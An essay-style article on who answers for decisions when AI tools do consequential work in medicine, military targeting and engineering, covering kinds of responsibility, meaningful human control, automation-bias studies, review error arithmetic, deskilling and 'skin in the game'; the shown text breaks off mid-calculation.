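# Professional responsibility when AI does the consequential work: military service, medicine and engineering

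## What it means for a professional to be responsible

Professional responsibility is the duty of people in certain occupations to answer for the decisions they make at work. This duty is unusually heavy for military officers, doctors and engineers, because an officer's choice of target, a doctor's choice of treatment or an engineer's design can kill someone. Such choices are the consequential work of a profession, the part of a task that determines what happens to a person. Until recently, whoever answered for this work had either done it or supervised another human who had. AI systems now do a growing share of it. Officers, doctors and engineers still have the duty to answer for it, but philosophers, lawyers and the professions themselves disagree about how much value that duty still has when an AI does the work.

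### One patient, several kinds of responsibility

BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks to her like a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates the same nodule as a likely cancer. Suppose a biopsy is inconclusive, the AI recommends removing half the thyroid, the endocrinologist approves, and a surgeon operates. The nodule turns out to be a cyst, and the operation has damaged a nerve to the vocal cords, leaving the patient hoarse for life. Who is responsible for the harm?

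The word "responsible" has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated with a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers, but he claimed that storms were responsible for the wreck. Doctors thought him responsible, meaning sane, and the courts held him responsible for the losses. Hart sorted these uses into four kinds, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. A slightly different division is more useful for a professional who works with AI.

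Anyone or anything that helped cause the harm is causally responsible for it, including the endocrinologist, the surgeon, the AI and the company that trained the AI. Causal responsibility does not imply fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets into her eye, breaks a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her for them.

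Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, whoever carries out the tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a lawyer's duties to a client. Before the AI produced any output, the endocrinologist already had a duty to see that her patient received competent care, and she would have had it even if a junior colleague or a machine had done every step.

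An accountable person must give reasons for a decision and may face blame or sanction for it. When the hospital reviews the operation, it will ask the endocrinologist to explain the decision, even though the software may have kept the better record. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from logs and data how a system reached an output, and warns against confusing it with accountability. An audit trail supplies evidence for holding a person to account, but it does not determine who that person should be.

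Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can exist without moral fault. A hospital commonly pays for the negligence of a doctor it employs, however well its managers behaved. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a court judging a claim against the doctor herself considers whether her decision-making as a whole fell short of what it could reasonably expect in the circumstances. The same article accepts that a doctor might in principle be liable for failing to use a highly accurate AI that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. The endocrinologist therefore risked liability whether she followed the tool or overruled it. If she had overruled it and the nodule had been cancer, the patient could have sued her for the delay.

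Finally, a person is blameworthy if others would be right to blame them, whether or not anyone does. The endocrinologist might explain each step to the review and pay damages through her insurer, yet deserve no blame. A careless doctor deserves some blame even if the patient happens to recover and the doctor never has to explain anything.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action if and only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) identifies these two conditions as central to Hart's theory of punishment and traces them back at least to Aristotle.

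The knowledge condition is harder to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. For John to deserve blame, it seems that he must have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what its consequences might be, and that he could have done something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was not aware of the first. The endocrinologist was aware of three of these. She knew that her patient would lose half his thyroid, what the surgical risks were, and that watching and waiting was an option. She did not know that the AI had misread the nodule, which made the operation a mistake.

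Ignorance does not always excuse. John may have thrown away the manual when he started work at the gym, or walked past a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that if he is to blame for his ignorance, he is also to blame for what he did in ignorance. The same would apply to the endocrinologist who skipped the training on the tool or never asked how it performs on cysts. But if blame requires awareness, John deserves blame for throwing away the manual only if he knew at the time that doing so was wrong and might have such results. If he did not know, his blame must rest on some earlier lapse, which raises the same question again. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have used this regress to argue that far fewer people deserve blame than we ordinarily suppose. Their opponents reply that people can deserve blame without awareness if they could and should have known.

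That reply has more force for professionals than for passers-by, because a profession tells its members what they have to know. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule. Knowing the rule is part of a driver's role, so the ignorance is no defence. There is much less agreement about what a doctor should know about an AI tool. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, published its position on AI at the end of August 2026. Its *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) acknowledges that medicine still had no consensus on guidance about matters as basic as privacy and disclosure. Until the profession sets a standard, the endocrinologist can contest the charge that she should have known.

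Control raises a different difficulty. The endocrinologist could refuse the recommendation, but she could not control how the AI arrived at it. Some philosophers infer that when a learning system errs, there may be nobody to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues against this inference using the case of another driver, who has epilepsy and knows that a seizure may come, but drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash but still seems blameworthy, having known of the risk, weighed it and set off. On this view, a commander or a doctor who uses a system while knowing the kinds of error it makes is in the same position. The chapter concedes that if nobody could have foreseen that kind of error, the knowledge condition fails and there may be no one to blame.

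### The professional bargain

A profession is an occupation with expert knowledge, controlled entry, its own ethical code and the power to discipline its members. Medicine fits the definition best. A doctor needs a degree and a licence, works under a code, and can lose the licence for breaking it. Military officers hold commissions and can face a court martial. Engineering fits the definition unevenly. In the United States, an engineer needs a state licence to seal the drawings for a public bridge, but most people who write software have no licence that a board could revoke.

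The definition rests on a bargain between a profession and society. Patients cannot tell good medical advice from bad beforehand, and often cannot afterwards, and commuters are no better able to judge the engineering of a bridge. Since outsiders are badly placed to check the work, society lets the profession do much of the checking. It also gives members autonomy in their judgments and a monopoly on the work, so only they may prescribe drugs or seal plans. In return, they agree to put the patient or the public ahead of themselves and to answer for the results. The American College of Physicians appealed to this bargain in its position paper, which, as quoted by epocrates, refers to "a duty of service" and medicine's "societally granted privilege of self-regulation". Soldiers have a harsher version of the bargain. The state holds the monopoly on force, lends it to them and regulates them closely,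 and an officer has much less freedom to refuse an assignment than a doctor has to decline a case.

Society grants a profession its monopoly and can take it back, so AI affects the bargain between society and the profession as well as the individual doctor. If a practitioner's approval adds nothing to a machine's output, the monopoly starts to look like a way to charge people for access to that output.

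### The argument that accountability becomes a formality

By the end of 2026 AI was doing consequential work in all three fields, though more in some than in others. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), including the technology investor Vinod Khosla, argue that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks, from taking a history to managing chronic disease. Microsoft reported in *Science* in October that its diagnostic system had outscored generalist physicians on simulated cases. The same month, Utah began to let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In the military, AI proposes targets. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who must answer for AI-derived target recommendations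 that the commander neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. In engineering the clearest change is in software, the branch with the weakest claim to be a profession. Decrypt reported in October that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code.

Put these developments beside the bargain and a worry takes shape, which one can set out as an argument.

1. A professional is accountable for a decision only if he or she reasons about it.
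2. A professional is accountable for a decision only if he or she holds a stake in its outcome.
3. When AI does the consequential work, the reasoning or the stake lapses, or both do.
4. So the professional's accountability becomes a formality.

Premise 1 is the judgment condition and premise 2 is the stake condition. Statement (4) is the conclusion, and it follows because if accountability requires both conditions, losing either one removes it. But "accountable" has to mean more here than having to answer. A hospital can require any employee to answer for anything, so even a scapegoat is accountable in that sense. The argument is about whether the person can give an answer worth having. If the endocrinologist merely signed, the only reason she can give the review for removing the thyroid is that the AI advised it.

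Two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, give the clearest recent statement of premises 1 and 2 in a commentary published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes its main passages. Parsons and Rodman grant that AI may take on more and more of diagnosis, but they argue that deciding what to do next is different because it has no single correct answer. Real patients often differ from the people in clinical trials because they have several illnesses at once, difficult circumstances or aims of their own. If the man with the thyroid nodule were a singer, a small risk to his voice might matter more to him than a fair chance of a slow-growing cancer, and no scan would show that preference. Good doctors therefore often depart from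 the technically correct answer, "and someone must answer for that deviation". Parsons and Rodman see this as the doctor's enduring role, and argue that a doctor truly owns the decision only if she "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome".

They give two reasons for the stake condition. A clinician who will have to answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again thinks about which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. Both are claims about how people behave, so evidence could support or refute them. They leave open whether a stake is part of what accountability is or only makes accountable people more careful. If it only makes them more careful, a machine that was just as careful with nothing to lose would do as well.

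Parsons and Rodman want doctors to welcome the machine's accuracy and keep owning the risk. They don't draw the pessimistic conclusion, which depends on premise 3. The case for that premise depends on what happens before sign-off, the human's formal approval of the machine's work. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, overstates the case when it contends that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing because the officer cannot inspect the premises behind the recommendation. An officer can check a target against other intelligence without inspecting the network, just as the endocrinologist could have ordered a second biopsy. War on the Rocks (2026) makes a subtler argument about the "triage trap", in which the AI determines which options reach the commander, who may reason carefully about three options and never learn that there was a fourth.

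Doctors report a similar unease. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians said they remain responsible although they do not control how the systems work. In the British interviews for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a doctor who signs the treatment orders wondered how much of the blame for bad AI advice "falls on the developers". *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, counted thirteen papers that leave responsibility with the clinician and two which observe that influence over the decision is spreading to vendors and workflow designers. These findings show that many doctors answer for more than they control, but they do not prove that doctors have stopped reasoning about their cases.

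All four steps are open to dispute. Filler's example of a ship's captain who loses her command over a negligent collision that occurred while she was asleep in her cabin counts against premise 1. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* requires less than premise 2, only that blame can affect the person, and a fully insured doctor about to retire still meets that test. Filler rejects premise 3 because he thinks a commander who sets the limits within which a system may act has exercised judgment in advance. He also rejects the conclusion, arguing that where nobody answers for what an AI did, an institution has let that happen by choice or by neglect. The American Medical Association resists the conclusion for different reasons. It insists that doctors stay in the loop (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) and would give developers and health organisations distinct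 responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler object less to the argument than to the remedy it suggests, which is to return the reasoning to the doctor. In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, they argue that keeping the physician in the loop will do more harm than good. If they are right, a hospital that protects the doctor's judgment for the sake of accountability does some harm to its patients.

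## Judgment: when a decision is still the professional's own

A hospital can keep a doctor in the loop without protecting her judgment, depending on what she does there. Professional judgment is the ability to decide, for reasons a competent colleague could examine, what to do in a particular case when rules and data leave more than one defensible choice. It includes technical skill, such as telling whether a nodule looks malignant, and practical and moral decisions, such as whether a singer should risk his voice to get rid of a slow-growing cancer. The judgment condition makes a professional's accountability depend on exercising this judgment.

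### Four ways to take part in a decision

A professional may decide without an AI tool, as when an endocrinologist scans a nodule, takes a biopsy and recommends surgery or waiting. She meets the judgment condition unless she acts only out of habit.

A doctor may treat an AI's rating of a scan as advice. She forms her own view of the scan, then weighs the rating against it, much as she would a radiologist's report. Doctors have long relied on findings they could not reproduce, and few people would say that a surgeon gives up responsibility by trusting a laboratory's blood count. The decision remains hers as long as the rating is one reason among several and she could explain why it did or did not outweigh the others.

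An AI may draft a recommendation that a doctor then signs or refuses. Her signature looks the same in the record whether she spent an hour on the scans or ten seconds. A useful test is whether she would still have signed if the recommendation had been wrong in a way that a competent colleague would notice. If so, she did not judge the case, and the judgment condition is not met. American engineering rules are meant to prevent signatures of this kind by requiring engineers to supervise work directly before they seal it.

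Or she may set rules in advance, for example by sitting on a committee that lets the AI send patients home without seeing a specialist if the nodule is small and the AI's risk score is low. Nobody at the hospital then reasons about the individual patient. Software engineers have begun to write such rules down systematically. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose treating human oversight as a set of requirements, like those for security or privacy. These requirements specify where human judgment applies, how people review or override outputs, and who stays accountable. They tested the method mostly on students and never in a real industrial project, so it is still some way from being a professional standard.

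Whether rules set in advance can meet the judgment condition depends on whether the professional must reason about each case or only about each kind of case. On the stricter reading, the condition fails whenever the machine acts unsupervised. On the looser one, a committee that studied the AI's errors and chose its thresholds carefully has exercised judgment, arguably more than a tired doctor who signs one recommendation after another. The looser reading fits existing practice better, because a doctor who leaves a standing order to give a drug whenever a patient's blood pressure passes a limit is responsible for doses she never sees. But the committee has judged only the kinds of case it considered, and some patients will eventually have combinations of problems that it didn't consider.

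### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons has produced the most detailed account of what a human must contribute. Campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but they did not agree on what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence anything important. Even an operator who has that influence may lack control if he does not understand what the system can do.

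Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man may see every reason to go outside and help someone in the street but be unable to, because his phobia does not respond to those reasons. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two conditions that the people and the machine must meet together.

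The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts on which those reasons depend. This sense of "respond" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether there are children near a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children if any were there, and would not report any if there were none. A system can have a good record without meeting these conditions. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies without fail, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The system's behaviour must also vary with the commander's reasons. If he would call off the attack on learning about the children, a system under his control would not go ahead with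 it.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame him or her for what it does. The name comes from cases like that of the driver with epilepsy, whose responsibility traces back to the decision to set off. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

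On this account, an officer can control an attack that he does not individually approve. The legal scholar Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch have enough control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this is possible in principle, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. An order requiring a general to understand an autonomous weapon before deploying it does not ensure that he does. He would have to know how accurate it is, how well it can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, how easily an enemy could tamper with it, and whether the staff could switch it off in time.

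The account needs amending for the professions, because tracking is satisfied if the system responds to the reasons of any human in the chain, even a programmer or a legislator. A diagnostic AI could therefore be under its manufacturer's meaningful control while the doctor who signs its reports contributes nothing. A patient who relies on the professional bargain expects more from the doctor. The sign-off counts as the doctor's judgment only if the doctor understands the system and its effects.

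Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, raises the more basic question of what human control is for. Her paper *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) observes that most policies for AI weapons rely heavily on human control or judgment to reduce risk, and argues that they need a careful classification of the ways people can exercise it. The purposes she distinguishes include preventing mistakes, having someone to hold responsible, respecting the dignity of the people affected, giving them a say, and maintaining trust in an institution. Each may call for a different arrangement. If the purpose is to prevent mistakes, an institution should use evidence to decide where to put a human, or whether to have one at all. If the purpose is to have someone who can answer for the decision, the institution has more freedom about where to place that person, but the person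 must know enough to give an answer. Hospitals usually want the doctor's signature to serve both purposes, and experiments can test whether it prevents mistakes.

### How experts respond to wrong advice

The main worry is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to miss a problem the machine did not flag, or to accept a wrong output. Most recent experiments measure the second error because it is easier to stage.

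The clearest measure of independent judgment is how often wrong advice leads an expert to abandon a right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts estimated again, this time with an AI's prediction shown. In about 7% of the aided estimates, wrong advice overturned an answer that had been right. An earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. Overall, the experts still did better with the AI than without it. Half of the estimates had a time limit, which made the errors from these reversals larger but no more frequent. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

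Estimates of a percentage also show how far an expert moves towards the advice. Researchers who study advice-taking often use a ratio:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored it, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave it about 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first estimate. These results don't prove that the experts had stopped thinking, since averaging the two estimates is sensible when an adviser is independent and about as good as the expert. The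 weight would be the same whether a pathologist looked again and was persuaded or simply split the difference.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to half of the physicians on three of the cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. The age of the model, GPT-4o, matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

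One remedy is to show the AI's output only when it is likely to be right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine American states, who decided how to treat patients with suspected acute respiratory failure. They made worse decisions with inaccurate predictions than with none. When the researchers withheld the inaccurate predictions, clinicians overtreated patients no more often than they would have alone, but they more often failed to treat patients who needed it. Perhaps some took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The effect appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before.

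Soldiers may resist wrong advice better than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. Participants identified something, received advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. The cadets were also not yet officers, and they were not under fire during the study.

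Unwarranted rejection of an AI's advice gets less attention than automation bias, but it matters as much to the value of a review. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows both. It compares 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with an AI's help with the same pathologists' unaided diagnoses. The AI was wrong in 120 of these. The pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of the 120, but had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those 93. Pathologists changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one only 12 times. Still, at most 39 of the 120 unaided answers were right, so they gave up at least three in ten of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

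### When a review does more harm than good

These experiments alone do not show whether a human reviewer is worth having. That depends on how often the AI errs, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many of its correct answers the reviewer overturns.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases in a day and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer who checks them all in eight hours has 28.8 seconds for each. She corrects five of the errors, which is respectable at that speed, but she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 990 correct answers, or about 20. Although she used her own judgment throughout, her review raised the number of errors from 10 to about 25 (10 − 5 + 20).

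Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of its correct answers that she overturns. The final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The table applies this formula to 1,000 cases, with rounded figures.

| Situation | AI's errors | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Final errors |
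|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| The reviewer signs everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| She catches every error | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| She overturns only 0.2% of right answers | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| The AI errs in 5% of cases | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| The AI errs in 10% of cases | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |

With an AI this accurate, even a reviewer who caught all ten errors would leave more errors than she found, unless she also became much more reluctant to overturn right answers. With a less accurate AI, the same reviewer can be useful. If she catches half of its errors and overturns 2% of its right answers, she reduces the total number of errors once the AI is wrong in more than roughly 4% of cases. A hospital that introduced review when its AI was mediocre may therefore need to reconsider the practice after an upgrade.

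The same calculation can be done with real figures from the lung study. The pathologists ended with the right diagnosis in 4,804 of the 5,264 readings and the wrong one in 460. The AI alone would have made 120 errors. The pathologists avoided 26 of those, but in 366 readings they gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI's was right. The AI helped them correct 477 of their own mistakes, but its results would have been better without them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an older trial with a similar result. In that 2024 trial, 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. The doctors in both studies were making their own diagnoses, however, rather than approving an AI's output. Reviewers whose task is to look for mistakes might overturn fewer right answers.

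Counting errors also treats them all as equal. If the five errors that the reviewer catches are missed cancers and the 20 that she introduces are unnecessary second biopsies, patients may be better off with 25 errors than with 10. Here, the review is worthwhile if the errors she catches would do, on average, more than four times as much harm as the ones she introduces.

She could instead review only the 100 cases that the AI identifies as most doubtful. Suppose these contain eight of the ten errors. She now has 288 seconds for each case. If she catches six of the eight errors and overturns 2% of the 92 right answers, the final total is about six errors. Here the professional combines two roles, judging the doubtful cases herself and setting a rule in advance for the other 900. The gain depends on how well the AI identifies doubtful cases, and someone has to check that from time to time by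 reviewing a sample of the rest.

These figures pose a problem for the judgment condition. A reviewer who signs everything causes no more harm than the AI alone, but her approval is only a formality. If she reasons about every case, she can explain each decision, but in the original example her patients suffer 15 additional errors. The kind of accountability Parsons and Rodman want is most valuable where human reasoning improves the decision, and an institution has to find out where that is.

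### Judgment as a skill that needs practice

A reviewer who meets one error in a hundred cases gets little practice at finding errors, and may get even less at making the original decision. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that this lack of practice could damage moral as well as technical ability. She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom as they acquire a craft, through repeated practice and learning from the results. Craftsmen's skills declined when factory machines took over the work that had maintained them, and moral skill may decline too if machines take over the situations in which people learn to make moral decisions. Vallor calls this moral deskilling. An officer who has never had to work out whether an attack would harm too many civilians is badly prepared to notice when a machine has got it wrong. Vallor does not think this decline is inevitable,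 since technology can also free people to practise moral skills or help them do it better.

*Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Helkala, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) summarises Sigurd Hovd's argument that institutions are the most likely source of ethical deskilling, because professional roles and institutions partly define military virtues. On this view, an army's officers could keep or lose their judgment whether or not the army adopts AI, depending on what it asks them to do.

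Direct evidence about moral skill is scarce, and the best-known evidence on deskilling concerns a visual skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the tool. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4%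 (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such help become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Their data cannot show this, because they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or never use it, and something else may have changed at the same time. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The largest falls in detection came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which might have dropped back towards the average anyway. Neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor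 the number of advanced adenomas showed a statistically significant fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patient groups differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully remove.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the tool and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

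The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had perhaps got out of the habit of using their skill rather than lost it. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up AI, but most hospitals will keep it, and their doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the tool fails or misleads them.

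Others accept that some skills will decline but deny that this is a loss. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, describe what happened as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on the other parts. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, distinguishing dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. Calculators and autopilots had similar effects. On this view, reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or wrong.

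Some evidence from beginners supports this. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on quality measures than trainees who learned conventionally, although they studied only six endoscopists. In the Polish data, however, examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before the tool was introduced. Different patients might explain the drop, but the figures contain no evidence that attention freed from one task had improved another.

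The comparison with calculators is also weaker for some skills than for others. An accountant who can no longer do long division has lost little, because she can still tell whether a total is plausible, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a polyp has lost part of what she needs to check the AI. The reply works only while professionals have other work to move on to. A doctor who moves from finding growths to deciding what to do about them keeps the more important half of her job. If an AI takes over that half as well, Vallor's argument applies fully.

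Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. If the tool finds growths that doctors miss, patients examined without it run a higher risk of a missed growth so that their doctors can stay competent. Randomised trials have generally found that these tools increase detection, but many observational studies have found no benefit, so nobody yet knows how large that risk is. Practice on simulators would avoid it, but hospitals would still have to test whether skill maintained on a simulator carries over to patients.

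## Risk: whether the professional must have something to lose

A doctor who has kept her skills may still sign carelessly if nothing happens to her when she is wrong. This worry motivates the stake condition. A professional could stand to lose her life, savings, good name or peace of mind, and the condition might hold for only one of these.

### What soldiers, doctors and engineers stand to lose

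Bodily risk is the chance that the work will kill or injure the person who does it. An infantry officer at the front faces it every day, while an officer who picks targets at a headquarters a thousand kilometres away faces very little. Doctors face a little, since they can catch infections from patients. An engineer may fall from a scaffold during an inspection, but she will almost certainly not be on her bridge if it collapses ten years after it opens.

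Legal and financial risk includes damages, fines, prison and the loss of a licence. Doctors and engineers who lose negligence cases seldom pay the damages themselves, because an insurer or employer does. Soldiers seldom face claims for damages, but a court martial can imprison them. Reputational risk is the chance that other people will think less of a professional and act on it. Colleagues may stop referring patients, clients may go elsewhere, or an army may pass an officer over for promotion.

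Moral risk is the chance of having to live with the harm one has done. Living with it can involve guilt, which is appropriate only if the person did something wrong. It can also involve what the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in his essay *Moral Luck*, called agent-regret. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders regret the death too, but the driver regrets it as the person who caused it, and may want to make amends in a way that they do not. His friends will rightly tell him that he is not to blame, yet they would think it strange if he felt no worse than a passer-by. A surgeon can feel the same about a patient who dies after a faultless operation.

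| Kind of risk | Soldiers | Doctors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | High in combat, almost none at a distant headquarters | Low, mostly from infection | Low, mostly on building sites |
| Legal and financial | Court martial, but seldom damages | Loss of licence; insurers or employers usually pay damages | Loss of licence, if they have one; insurers or firms usually pay damages |
| Reputational | Promotion and command | Referrals and hospital posts | Future contracts |
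| Moral | Over people killed, on either side | Over a patient they have usually met | Over strangers, often years later |

The table already rules out the version of the stake condition that requires bodily risk. If accountability required it, hardly any engineer would ever have been accountable for a bridge. Bodily risk could matter only for a reason specific to killing in war.

### Paying for failure

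The oldest case for the stake condition rests on incentives. Hammurabi's code, a Babylonian law about 3,800 years old, condemned a builder to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis admire this rule. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), they explain that a builder always knows more about a house than the buyer does, can save money where nobody will look, such as in the foundations, and can fool an inspector. Once his own life depends on the house, he has no reason to hide anything. Taleb and Sandis would also accept a financial loss large enough to deter, and they count a surgeon's damaged reputation as a stake. But they consider it morally mandatory that anyone whose actions might harm others be exposed to some loss.

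Taleb and Sandis are most concerned about harms that are rare and large. Suppose a hospital manager earns a bonus in every good year and leaves after the first bad one. If each year has a probability *F* of being good, she can expect *F*/(1 − *F*) bonuses, which is four if *F* is 80% and nine if it is 90%. This number does not depend on the size of the eventual disaster, so she gains from any change that makes disasters rarer but much worse, even if patients are worse off overall. She also cannot excuse the disaster as bad luck. Taleb and Sandis argue that someone who knows that an action ends in tragedy once in 1,000 times cannot justify performing it thousands of times by saying that each one is probably safe. If a hospital's AI misreads one scan in 1,000 and reads 100,000 a year, the hospital should expect about 100 misread scans a year.

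The incentive argument can be put into numbers. Suppose that an engineer can commission an independent check of a design for $1,000. Without the check, the design has a 1% chance of a failure that costs $1 million. With it, the chance is 0.2%. The average loss falls from $10,000 to $2,000, so the check saves $8,000 and is plainly worth its price. Now suppose that the engineer pays for the check herself, cares only about money, and would bear a share *s* of the loss. She will commission the check only if

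*s* × (0.01 − 0.002) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

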